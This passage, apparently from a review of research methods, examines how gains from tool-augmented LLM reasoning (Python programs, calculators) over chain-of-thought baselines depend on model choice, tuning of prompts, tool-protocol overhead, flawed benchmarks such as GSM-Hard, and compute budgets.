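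If researchers required the no-tool model to follow the tool system's method, it would have to evaluate arcsines for thousands of pairs in words and would almost certainly fail. That run would show how badly the model imitates Python and greatly overstate how much the tool helps with the problem. Free chain of thought lets the model look for the shorter argument, so it is the better control for deciding whether a tool is worth having. Making the model run its own program in words is better for finding out whether execution is the reason the tool helps. Neither kind of no-tool prompt always performs better, so Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, recommend testing several of both.

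## Gains reported when the two sides use different models

Chain of thought is a fair baseline for a tool-augmented method only if both use the same model. Gao et al. and Chen et al., who introduced program-aided prompting in late 2022, each ran both chain of thought and their own method on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing version of GPT-3. But in their abstract, Gao et al. report their gain over a different model.

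### Changing the model and adding Python

The comparison in the abstract is with Google's PaLM 540B. Codex with Python scored 72.0% on GSM8K, 15 points above PaLM's 56.9% with chain of thought. But Codex with chain of thought and no tool scored 65.6%, which is 8.7 points above PaLM. Python added the other 6.4 points, so more than half of the lead came from changing the model.

The table gives the gains on GSM8K from both papers. The program score always comes from Codex with a Python interpreter.

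| Study | No-tool baseline | Baseline score | Program score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 72.0% | 15.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex, 40 votes on both sides | 78.0% | 80.4% | 2.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 71.6% | 14.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | 63.1% | 71.6% | 8.5 |
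| Chen and colleagues | Codex with a calculator | 65.4% | 71.6% | 6.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex, 40 votes on both sides | 78.0% | 80.0% | 2.0 |

Gao and colleagues present the PaLM comparison as evidence that a model with a tool can beat a much larger model without one. Codex has about a third as many parameters as PaLM 540B. The comparison can help someone choose between two complete systems, but it does not measure how much Python contributes.

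A cross-model comparison can also make a gain look smaller, because PaLM was better than Codex at some of the easier word problems. On SVAMP, Codex scored 74.8% with chain of thought and 79.4% with programs, a gain of 4.6 points. PaLM scored 79.0% with chain of thought, so Codex with programs leads it by only 0.4 points. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the gain is 6.5 points over Codex and 0.6 over PaLM. Gao and colleagues list scores for both models on seven sets, and on four of them the comparison with PaLM gives the smaller gain.

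Chen and colleagues seem to mix the two baselines when they discuss SVAMP. They report a 4-point improvement and attribute its small size to the simplicity of the questions. In their table, though, Codex gained 7.2 points, from 76.4% with chain of thought to 83.6% with programs. Only PaLM, which scored 79.0%, or 79.8% with a calculator, was about 4 points below Codex with programs.

The gain from writing programs instead of using chain of thought also varies a lot between models, even when the same model does both. On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gained 18.9 points. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was much better at chain of thought and gained only 4.5 points (from 65.3% to 69.8%). Comparing the newer model's programs with the older model's chain of thought would give a gain of 22.9 points, larger than either model's own gain.

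### Three chain-of-thought scores for Codex

Even when both sides use the same model, the baseline can differ between papers. With chain of thought and greedy decoding, Codex scored 65.6% on GSM8K for Gao and colleagues, 63.1% for Chen and colleagues and 60.1% for Wang and colleagues. The program scores are much closer together, at 72.0% for Gao and colleagues and 71.6% for Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report a larger gain (8.5 points compared with 6.4) because their baseline is lower. With 60.1% as the baseline, the gain for Gao and colleagues would be 11.9 points.

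The order of the worked examples may explain some of the spread. Gao and colleagues tested three orderings and found a standard deviation of 1.1 points for chain of thought and 0.16 for programs. The chain-of-thought deviation is small next to the 5.5-point gap between the highest and lowest baselines. Their paper contains two of the three figures. An appendix table on the role of variable names lists chain of thought at 63.1% and programs at 71.8%, a gain of 8.7 points.

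The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with a calculator. Gao and colleagues note that a calculator improved Codex's chain-of-thought score by only 2.3 points, while programs improved it by 6.4. But the calculator's gain is measured from 63.1%, and the gain from programs is measured from 65.6%. If a calculator also added 2.3 points to the higher score, the result would be 67.9%, 4.1 points below the score with programs.

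*MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports two different scores for GPT-4 on MATH without a tool, 50.36% in the introduction and 42.5% in the results table. With OpenAI's code interpreter, GPT-4 scores 69.7%, so the gain is either 19.3 or 27.2 points.

### Voting on both sides

With 40 votes on each side, the gain from programs on GSM8K falls to 2.4 points for Gao and colleagues and 2.0 for Chen and colleagues. Both papers use a chain-of-thought score of 78.0%, probably taken from Wang and colleagues, who had published that figure for Codex.

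Voting raised Codex's chain-of-thought score by 17.9 points, from 60.1% to 78.0%, but raised its program score by only 8.4, from 72.0% to 80.4%. This is probably because voting and Python correct many of the same mistakes. If one reply contains an addition error, replies without it usually outnumber it, and Python avoids the error altogether. Voting multiplies the computation needed, but a system that already uses it has fewer errors left for an interpreter to remove.

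Voting does little to narrow the gain when the numbers are large. On FinQA, a set of company finance questions with numbers in the millions, Chen and colleagues measured a gain from programs of 24.1 points without voting (40.4% to 64.5%) and 23.7 with it (44.4% to 68.1%). When the arithmetic is too hard for the model, its replies scatter over different wrong numbers, and the right one may never appear.

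Chen and colleagues report that Codex gained about 12 points on average across seven sets of questions. The three financial sets raised this average, with a mean gain of 16.9 points, compared with 8.1 on the four sets of mathematics word problems.

### A zero-shot comparison with a copied baseline

Chen and colleagues also tested programs without worked examples. Their system scored 57.0% on GSM8K, compared with 40.5% for zero-shot chain of thought, a gain of 16.5 points. They took the 40.5% from Kojima and colleagues, who had measured it on text-davinci-002. Chen and colleagues call that model GPT-3.

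Their table doesn't name the model behind the program score. It lists only a size of 150 billion parameters, the same as for the GPT-3 baselines, so a reader would assume that GPT-3 also wrote the programs. But the code released for the zero-shot GSM8K test calls code-davinci-002, a Codex model. If that code produced the published score, the table compares Codex with GPT-3.

The difference between the two models could be large enough to explain the whole gain. With worked examples and chain of thought, Codex scored 63.1% and GPT-3 scored 46.9%, a gap of 16.2 points. The gap may be different without examples, and only a zero-shot chain-of-thought score for Codex would show how much Python contributed. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3 for both methods in the few-shot setting, where programs raised its score from 46.9% to 60.4%. That 13.5-point gain is better evidence that programs help GPT-3.

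### Larger numbers in GSM-Hard

The largest same-model gain in the two papers is on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K in which Gao and colleagues put a much larger number into each question. Codex scored 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain of thought, a gain of 38.1 points, which is about six times the gain on GSM8K. The paper's text gives the scores as 61.5% and 20.1% and rounds the gain to 40 points, and two appendix tables give the chain-of-thought score as 23.3%.

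Gao and colleagues rewrote the prompt's worked examples with larger numbers, but the chain-of-thought score only rose from 23.3% to 23.8%, so the prompt did not cause the low score. One question shows how Codex goes wrong with large numbers. When a bag marked $140 has a 5% discount, Codex correctly works out that 95% of 140 is 133. In GSM-Hard, the bag costs $3,921,772.0722, and Codex again takes 95% of the price but writes $3,730,654.07 instead of $3,725,683.47.

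Gao and colleagues used a fairly loose standard when they found that 16 of 25 solutions had nearly the same steps in both versions. In one problem where they count the two solutions as identical, Pete buys two boxes of 90 contact lenses at $100 a box, with 10% off, and the question is how much each pair of lenses costs. In the original version, Codex ignored the discount and answered $1.11, although the right answer is $2. In the GSM-Hard version, it applied the discount but left out the cost of the second box, and a calculator would not have corrected either error.

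The program score also fell, from 72.0% on GSM8K to 61.2% on GSM-Hard. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so arithmetic errors cannot explain this drop. Either Codex wrote worse programs for the altered questions or some reference answers are wrong.

Gao and colleagues made most of the answer key by rerunning programs that had solved the original questions, so the key may contain errors. For 71% of the questions, they used the first program their system wrote. For most of the rest, they sampled new programs for up to 100 rounds until one solved the original question.

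This method assumes that a program with the right answer to the original question also has the right reasoning. A program that calculates 2 + 2 when the question calls for 2 × 2 still gets 4, but if the first 2 becomes 409,201, it returns 409,203 instead of 818,402. A program that took dozens of attempts to find is more likely to be right by this kind of coincidence. Gao and colleagues found no faulty programs among the 25 they checked, but even if 3% of all the programs were faulty, a random sample of 25 would contain none nearly half the time.

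Liao and colleagues found more impossible questions like the bumper-car one, with answers such as negative ages or fractions of a person. In one question, the key gives a negative number of cups, which their system MARIO, a mix of written reasoning and code, identified as impossible. They report that in such cases MARIO may not give the answer, or may round a fraction, even when its code has computed the number in the key. They also found that the worked solutions supplied with GSM-Hard still contain the old GSM8K numbers, and they advise against using the set until someone fixes these errors.

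Faulty questions in GSM-Hard may have changed the ranking of systems. A version of MARIO scored higher than ToRA-Code on GSM8K (74.5% to 72.6%) but lower on GSM-Hard (53.2% to 56.0%). Liao and colleagues blame the test for their system's lower score. They had an obvious interest in that explanation, and without a count of the faulty questions it is hard to say how much of the difference the faults explain.

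Few GSM-Hard scores were published after 2024. Newer models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than Codex did, so the gap between chain of thought and programs has probably narrowed.

### Baselines for models trained to use a tool

Program-aided prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so researchers can easily run the same model on both sides of the comparison. Training a model to use a tool changes its weights, so it is less clear what counts as the same model. Researchers can compare the trained system with the original model, a copy of the original trained only on text solutions, or the trained system itself with its tool removed.

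Liao and colleagues list scores for comparing ToRA with several baselines. ToRA is a 2023 system that Gou and colleagues trained to write text and code. Its 7-billion-weight version, built on Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.8% on GSM8K and 40.1% on MATH. The other models in the table also start from Llama 2 7B but use no tool. They include a model trained with RFT, a method that adds correct model-written solutions to the training data, and WizardMath, which was trained on a large set of rewritten problems.

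| No-tool baseline | GSM8K | ToRA's gain (points) | MATH | ToRA's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 13.3% | 55.5 | 4.1% | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 trained on text solutions | 41.3% | 27.5 | 7.2% | 32.9 |
| Llama 2 trained with RFT | 51.2% | 17.6 | – | – |
| WizardMath | 54.9% | 13.9 | 10.7% | 29.4 |

On GSM8K, the gain over WizardMath is only a quarter of the gain over the original model. Text-only training can therefore teach a model most of what ToRA learned about school word problems. On MATH, the gain stays near 30 points over every baseline, which is stronger evidence that the tool helps. ToRA learned from solutions written by GPT-4, and none of the text-only models trained on the same data, so better training data could explain part of every gain in the table.

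The 7-billion-parameter version of MARIO started from Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 with extra training on mathematics and code. Llemma scored 36.4% on GSM8K with chain of thought and 40.1% when prompted to write Python programs, so access to Python added 3.7 points. Training on 82,000 solutions that mix text and code added another 30.0 points, bringing MARIO to 70.1%. Liao and colleagues did not train a copy of Llemma on text-only solutions to the same problems, so it is unclear how many of those 30 points depend on access to Python.

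The starting model matters just as much when researchers compare two trained tool systems. MARIO scored 47.0% on MATH, 6.9 points above ToRA, and Liao and colleagues attribute its strength on harder problems mainly to the written analysis in its solutions. But MARIO started from Llemma, which scored 18.0% on MATH before any tool training, while ToRA started from Llama 2, which scored 4.1%. Liao and colleagues also trained DeepSeekMath 7B on 28,800 of their solutions. It reached 56.1% on MATH, 11.7 points above Llemma trained on the same solutions, a larger gap than the one between MARIO and ToRA.

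Cheng and colleagues report two of the three baselines for TRICE, the tool systems they built in 2026 from Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 30 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

| Model | Original, no tool | Trained, tool removed | Trained, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRICE-4B | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| TRICE-30B | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.9% |

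Cheng and colleagues use the original models as the baseline and report gains of 14.0 and 14.8 points. Compared with the trained models without their tool, the gains are 10.5 and 9.1. The difference, 3.5 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger, is an improvement in ordinary text reasoning that the models keep when they have no interpreter. (The averages are not plain means of the five scores. With plain means, the smaller model's gains would be 14.4 and 12.4 points.)

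Removing the tool does not always give the smaller gain. If training has damaged a model's ability to reason in text alone, the model scores badly without its tool and the tool looks more useful than it is. An early version of the 4-billion-weight model, which had learned only from solutions that used a sandbox, is an extreme case. It scored 53.5% with the tool on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems from ByteDance, and the finished TRICE-4B scored 71.3%. The gain for each depends on the baseline:

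| Baseline on BeyondAIME | Early version's gain (points) | TRICE-4B's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without the tool (54.3%) | −0.8 | 17.0 |
| Original model with the tool (50.3%) | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| Trained model without the tool (34.1% and 58.5%) | 19.4 | 12.8 |

The early version scored slightly lower than the original model, which had no tool, but 19.4 points higher than the same weights without the tool. When Cheng and colleagues added text-only solutions to the training data, the score with the tool hardly changed (53.0%), but the score without it rose to 49.0%, so the apparent gain from the tool fell to 4.0 points.

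The missing baseline for TRICE-4B is a copy of Qwen3 given the same amount of training on the same problems, but reasoning only in text. This copy might score higher than the 58.5% that TRICE-4B reaches without its tool, because all of its training would have been in reasoning without a tool. In that case, 12.8 points would overstate how much the tool adds. This baseline requires training a second model, but it is the best one for deciding whether to train a model on tool use or on text.

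Cheng and colleagues also compare different models, much as was done with PaLM in 2022. TRICE-30B with its tool scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME, ahead of two much larger models that reasoned only in text, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 76.8% and a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 with 71.8%. They conclude that a tool gives a model abilities that a larger model cannot match by reasoning in text alone. The test does not show whether TRICE-30B would keep its lead if the larger models also had a tool. The text-only baseline has also improved since Qwen3. Qwen3.5-35B, a newer model of similar size to TRICE-30B, averaged 74.7% on the five sets without a tool, and using it as the baseline cuts the gain from 14.8 points to 7.2.

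To measure the effect of training, a comparison can give both sides the tool. GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use a code sandbox, averaged 71.6% with it before Cheng and colleagues applied their training method and 80.3% afterwards. The 8.7-point gain therefore comes from the training.

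## Different prompts and the cost of the tool protocol

A tool system and its chain-of-thought baseline need different prompts, even when they use the same model. The tool system's prompt has to describe the tool and show how to call it, and the software has to stop the model at each call and pass back the result. These instructions, the call format and the extra turns make up the tool protocol, which can change how a model reasons even if it never calls the tool. Researchers may also have put more work into one prompt than the other.

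### Tuning one prompt and not the other

For their program-writing prompts, Chen and colleagues generally wrote 10 to 20 worked examples for a set of questions, tried different selections on a small validation set, and used the best four to eight. They don't say whether the chain-of-thought prompts went through the same selection. The PaLM scores among their baselines came from eight examples that Wei and colleagues had written without tuning.

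When Chen and colleagues drew two examples at random from a pool of 20, the GSM8K score varied by as much as 7 points between draws, though it varied less with more examples in the prompt. If the scores of different selections had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten selections would score about 3 points above the average one, more than a third of the 8.5-point gain that Codex showed on GSM8K. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the best selection on a small validation set is not always the best on the test set.

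To discourage Codex from reasoning in comments when it had no worked examples, Chen and colleagues subtracted 2 from the score the model gives the `#` token before scores are converted to probabilities. This multiplies the token's odds by e⁻², or about one seventh, so a 50% chance drops to about 12%. They chose this value because it worked best in a preliminary study, and they report that it greatly improved the results. The baseline had no such adjustment because they copied it from Kojima and colleagues. It was still somewhat tuned, since Kojima and colleagues had chosen "Let's think step by step" as the best of 16 sentences. A fairer procedure would give both methods the same number of tuning attempts on the same validation questions.

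### Stronger baselines in 2023

Jacovi and colleagues wrote new worked examples for the prompts with and without tools, partly because well-known published examples may have been in the models' training data. They tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and three Google models, Flan-UL2 20B, Flan-PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 540B. The models learned to use tools only from examples in the prompt. They used a calculator for GSM8K and for DROP, a set of numerical questions about a paragraph of text. For StrategyQA and MuSiQue, which test general knowledge, they used Google Search.

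For each of the four sets, Jacovi and colleagues wrote solutions to eight training questions in the format of every method, 184 solutions in all. They used these to make prompts with three, five and seven examples. They ran 342 experiments, each with up to 500 questions, or 250 for GPT-3 because of the cost.

There were two ways to use the calculator. In the Inline method, the model writes a call in square brackets in the middle of its solution. For example, one question states that 240 boys make up 40% of a school and asks for the number of girls. Flan-PaLM 540B called the calculator with 240 / 40 and got 6, then with 6 × 100 and got 600, and then worked out that 60% of 600 is 360. In Check & Fix, the model writes an ordinary chain of thought, and the software runs each calculation it finds through the calculator. The model then compares the results with its text and rewrites any step that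 is wrong.

One baseline was ordinary chain of thought. The other used the Inline prompt with the calculator switched off, so the model wrote the call and then made up the result itself. The table gives the average GSM8K accuracy over the three prompts:

| Model | Chain of thought | Inline, calculator off | Inline, calculator on | Check & Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
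| Flan-PaLM 540B | 69.7% | 71.2% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 47.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 45.8% |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 20.2% | 4.3% | 26.3% | 24.1% |

A method with a calculator came first for three of the four models, but two of the leads are tiny. GPT-3's lead of 0.3 points is two more correct answers out of 750, and Flan-PaLM 62B's lead of 0.1 points is one out of 1,500. Flan-UL2's lead is 6.1 points, but it depends on the three-example prompt, where chain of thought scored only 7.2%. With five and seven examples, chain of thought scored 27.2% and 26.2%, slightly ahead of Inline's 26.2% and 26.0%.

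The choice of baseline also matters a lot for Flan-UL2. Turning the calculator on in the Inline prompt raised its score by 22.0 points, more than three times its gain over chain of thought. With the calculator off, the model was very bad at making up the results inside the brackets. Toolformer, an early tool system, used this kind of baseline, with the tool turned off.

A prompt without a tool had the best average in 10 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, including all eight on DROP and StrategyQA. Chain of thought and the tool-style prompts were about equally strong baselines, each doing better in half of the combinations.

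The number of examples could also change the result. On DROP, Flan-PaLM 540B with Check & Fix scored 76.0% with three examples and 45.0% with seven, while its chain-of-thought score only fell from 77.2% to 74.2%. A researcher who used only the longer prompt would have found that the calculator lowered the score by 29 points instead of one.

The calculator was no more useful on questions with larger numbers. It helped Flan-UL2, but more on easier questions than on harder ones. The models called their tools in most cases, so a lack of use does not explain the results. Jacovi and colleagues sampled 50 wrong answers from the tool runs with five examples in the prompt. In the calculator runs, about 80% of the errors came from giving the calculator the wrong input and 20% from misusing a correct result, so a better calculator would not have prevented them.

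Tools also made the answers more expensive, because at each call the software resends the whole prompt with the solution so far and the new result. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 processed an average of 1,418 prompt tokens per question without a calculator, 3,453 with Inline and 7,548 with Check & Fix. The answers grew much less, from 58 tokens to 62 with Inline and 75 with Check & Fix. Jacovi and colleagues put the extra cost across their tests at 5 to 10 times for prompts and 2 to 5 times for answers. Their abstract mentions "orders of magnitude", which is too strong for the calculator. Providers can make repeated prompts cheaper by storing the part the model has already processed.

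They list five common pitfalls in earlier studies and recommend a remedy for each:

| Pitfall | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Changing the tool and the way of using it at the same time | Give every method the same tools |
| Making the model without a tool follow the tool system's format | Test several no-tool prompts, both free-form and structured |
| Using one model | Test several models |
| Using one prompt with one set of examples | Repeat the test with different sets of examples |
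| Ignoring the cost | Count the prompt tokens and answer tokens of every method |

The study has its own weaknesses. Jacovi and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their three prompts for each method all drew on the same eight questions. A calculator also does less than Python, which raised Codex's score on GSM8K by several points. *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) limits its conclusion to tool use taught by a few examples, and training models to use tools seems more promising.

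### Splitting the gap into three parts

In the 2023 study, the calculator mostly made little difference. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that a calculator lowered accuracy by 14 to 33 points, and tried to find out which part of the tool system was responsible. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 500 GSM8K questions, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences. For the question about Natalia's clips, one version adds that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer. The other versions add background information, rumours or the same facts in different words.

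The calculator was the only tool. To use it, the model had to write a structured request, known as a function call, which the software passed to the calculator. Zhang and colleagues started with chain of thought and added the parts of this system one at a time. They first changed the prompt to the style of a tool system but gave the model no tool. They then let the model call a dummy calculator, which returned a placeholder instead of a result. Finally, they switched on the real calculator. The table gives the average accuracy over all five versions of the questions:

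| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Dummy calculator | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Real calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

The difference between each row and the one above it measures the effect of one change. For Qwen3-4B these are

- prompt format: 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60
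- protocol: 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20
- execution: 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

and the total is −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points, which equals the gap between the real calculator and chain of thought. The scores in the middle cancel out, so the three parts always add up to the whole gap.

Qwen3-32B lost 12.84 points from the prompt format and 27.64 from the protocol, and gained 24.84 from execution, for a net loss of 15.64. GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.96 points from the format and 37.92 from the protocol, and gained 27.76 from execution, for a net loss of 14.12. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the protocol a tool-use tax.

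They also checked whether the calculator let the models solve questions they had not solved with chain of thought. Qwen3-4B gave 673 answers that were right with the real calculator and wrong with the dummy, but it had also got 603 of them right with chain of thought. The calculator was therefore essential for only 70 of the 2,500 answers. For the other two models the number was 40 or fewer.

### Problems with the dummy calculator

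The tool prompt tells the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". A model that follows this instruction and gets back a placeholder has no number to continue with. The low scores with the dummy calculator therefore reflect the missing results as well as the burden of calling a tool.

This affects two of the three parts. Suppose the useless replies alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 20 points. The protocol would then account for a loss of 34.20 points instead of 54.20. The gain from execution would shrink from 21.44 points to 1.44, because the other 20 points would only reverse the harm done by the dummy's replies. The net loss of 33.36 points would not change, since it doesn't depend on the dummy.

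The order of the reasoning and the answer could also explain part of the loss. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write its calculations first, while the tool prompt asks for the final answer followed by a brief explanation. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a chain of thought written after the answer gave almost no benefit. A model that follows the tool prompt may write no reasoning before its answer except the expressions it sends to the calculator. Qwen3-4B made only 1.41 calls per question, and Zhang and colleagues attribute 58% of its wrong answers to too few calculation steps.

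An attempt to repair the system supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when the model was finishing too early and make it use the calculator again. On 250 held-out questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%. Asking the model to reason in words before the next call raised it to 74.88%. Chain of thought still scored 82.64% on the same questions, even though only the tool system received this extra tuning.

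In another test, the software returned the correct final answer to every call, whatever the model had asked for. Qwen3-4B's score rose to 89.20%, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.24%, below the 90.72% it scored with chain of thought. GPT-4.1-mini seems to have struggled to use a correct result, but the returned answers could also have misled it. For example, in the question about the clips, a model might ask for 48 / 2, receive the final answer of 72, add Natalia's 48 clips from April and answer 120.

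The gap between chain of thought and the calculator was wider on questions without distractors, although Zhang and colleagues present their result as a weakness of tools when questions contain them. On the original questions, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with chain of thought and 51.2% with the calculator, a gap of 39.8 points. The other two models also had wider gaps on the original questions than on average. Distractors lowered the chain-of-thought scores but left the calculator scores about the same.

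The original questions were easy. All three models solved 91% to 94% of them with chain of thought, so even a perfect tool could have added only 6 to 9 points. The results show that a rigid protocol can badly hurt small and mid-sized models on simple arithmetic, but not how a strong model would do with Python on a problem that needs it.

### Other models and harder problems

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, also used a dummy, but theirs replied "no information" to every call. They gave six open models the 336 MATH-500 problems with plain numerical answers, along with a calculator and an equation solver. The models could write freely and call a tool up to six times. The table gives the average accuracy over five wordings of the instructions, and the last two columns are the differences between the conditions:

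| Model | Chain of thought | Dummy tools | Real tools | Protocol (points) | Execution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 79% | 82% | −3 | +3 |
| Phi-4 | 84% | 76% | 76% | −8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 20% | 30% | −36 | +10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 84% | 86% | −1 | +2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77% | 65% | 68% | −12 | +3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80% | 65% | 64% | −15 | −1 |

The protocol lowered every model's score, but only Llama lost as much as the models with the dummy calculator on GSM8K. The real tools made up for the loss in only two cases, and Gemma finished just one point ahead of its chain of thought. The protocol column also includes the effect of the loop's limits, which stopped the model after 1,536 tokens, so some of the loss may come from replies that were cut off.

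Wording mattered more when the models had tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this for each pair of models. If D(w) is the difference between two models' accuracy under wording w, their wording spread is

S = max D(w) − min D(w).

A spread of 10 points means rewording the instructions can move the gap between the two models by 10 points. On the MATH-500 problems, the spread was larger with tools than with chain of thought for 5 of the 15 pairs and smaller for none. The study treats these counts as exploratory. A chemistry question from the same study shows one possible cause. When asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings of the instructions. Under the fifth, it counted in words instead and got the wrong answer.

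Tools also affect models differently on the same test. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports mathematics scores for three open models with and without tools. With tools, Qwen3-30B-Instruct lost 4.13 points and used 31% fewer reasoning tokens. GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.96 points with almost the same number of tokens, while Qwen3-Coder-30B, which specializes in programming, gained 10.47 points with 43% fewer. Qwen3-30B-Instruct may have lost points because it wrote short programs in place of reasoning that it needed. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) also finds weak or negative gains on mathematics. On MATH and Omni-MATH, the models sometimes used fewer tokens with Python but did not necessarily get more answers right.

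On harder problems, the gains from using a tool can be much larger than these losses. *MathConstraint* (2026) contains 329 computer-generated combinatorial problems, many of which require a long search. With Python, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%. These net gains already include any losses from the protocol. Claude gained the most partly because it reasoned less than the other models when it had no tool.

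Extra turns do not seem to explain gains of this kind. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models on predicting the next step in a long process. The models first worked with Python, then the researchers switched off code execution but left the earlier results in the conversation. The models got several more attempts, but their accuracy stayed between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing among 220 options.

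### Lower scores without tool calls

Cheng and colleagues measured the downside of a tool prompt without using a dummy tool. They gave three Qwen3 models the BeyondAIME problems with and without access to Python, and collected 400 replies in each condition.

| Model | No tool | Python available | Change (points) | Calls per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | −4.0 | 0.07 |
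| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | −8.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | −11.8 | 1.38 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost 8 points although it made almost no Python calls. Python's output cannot have caused this, so the likely cause is the change in the prompt. The share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts also fell, from 79% to 68%. The smaller reasoning model lost 4 points, a difference of 16 replies out of 400, which could be chance.

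Cheng and colleagues conclude that tool prompts easily disrupt the reasoning of models trained to think at length, but not that of ordinary instruction-following models. Their table does not support this, because the Instruct model lost the most. They also didn't test which part of the prompt caused the losses, for example by offering Python in different words.

### Training a model to follow the protocol

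Training can teach a model the protocol, but the model may learn the format before it learns to use the tool well. Cheng and colleagues print a reply from an early stage of training, in which the model had to work out how many parts ten planes divide space into. It started with sensible programs, then called a tool under a name that the software did not recognise. It kept getting an error message, importing the same library again and repeating the faulty call, for more than 80 calls. The model then listed combinations of planes until it reached its token limit, without giving the answer, 64.

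A model trained to use a tool can also lose some of its ability to work without one. After Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained only on solutions that used Python, its text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and it ran out of tokens in 44% of its text-only replies, up from none before the training. When the training data also included text-only solutions, it ran out of tokens in 19% of them.

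For their full training method, they first compared two larger models as sources of training solutions. GPT-OSS-120B used Python on 99.7% of problems and wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% and wrote longer, self-contained programs. Qwen3-4B learned more from the short pieces. It made an average of 29.3 calls per reply after training on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and only 1.2 after training on MiniMax-M2.7's, and its replies were about half as long.

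They then kept the problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with Python than without. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the 4-billion-weight model scored 75.0% with Python after training on these problems, compared with 69.6% after training on randomly chosen ones. Adding text-only solutions raised the score to 78.3%, and dropping every solution longer than 16,000 tokens raised it to 82.5%.

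The last stage was reinforcement learning on 4,325 hard problems, each in a version with Python and a version without. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME with Python and 71.0% without it. Python access therefore added 11.5 points, whereas before training it had lowered the same model's score by 8.0 points.

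## Unequal budgets, selected questions, scoring and chance

A comparison of two systems can mislead even if they use the same model and equally good prompts. A larger budget for one system, the way researchers sort the questions, the scoring or chance can create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

### Comparison at equal cost

Voting over many replies raises accuracy without any new idea, as Codex's scores with 40 votes showed. A method that uses ten times the computation of one chain of thought may score higher for the same reason, so a fairer baseline is chain of thought with the same computation budget.

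*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for several prompting methods, including multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Six copies debating for three rounds make 18 calls to the model. Voting with up to 20 calls matched or beat debate on all five sets of questions. Extra computation did not explain every gain, though. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 did far better with Tree of Thoughts, a search through partial solutions, than with voting with the same budget, while GPT-3.5 did worse with Tree of Thoughts.

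The budget can be measured in calls, total tokens or price. Wang, Jain and colleagues write total tokens as t = n_I + n_O and price as c = α₁n_I + α₂n_O, where n_I is the number of tokens the model reads, n_O is the number it writes, and α₁ and α₂ are the prices per token read and written. The choice matters for tools because the model usually rereads the conversation after every call, as in the tests by Jacovi and colleagues. Suppose a tool system reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, while a chain of thought reads 300 and writes 500. The two use the same budget if only written tokens count. If all tokens count, the tool system's 3,500 would cover six chains of thought, which need 300 + 6 × 500 = 3,300 because the software has to process the question only once.

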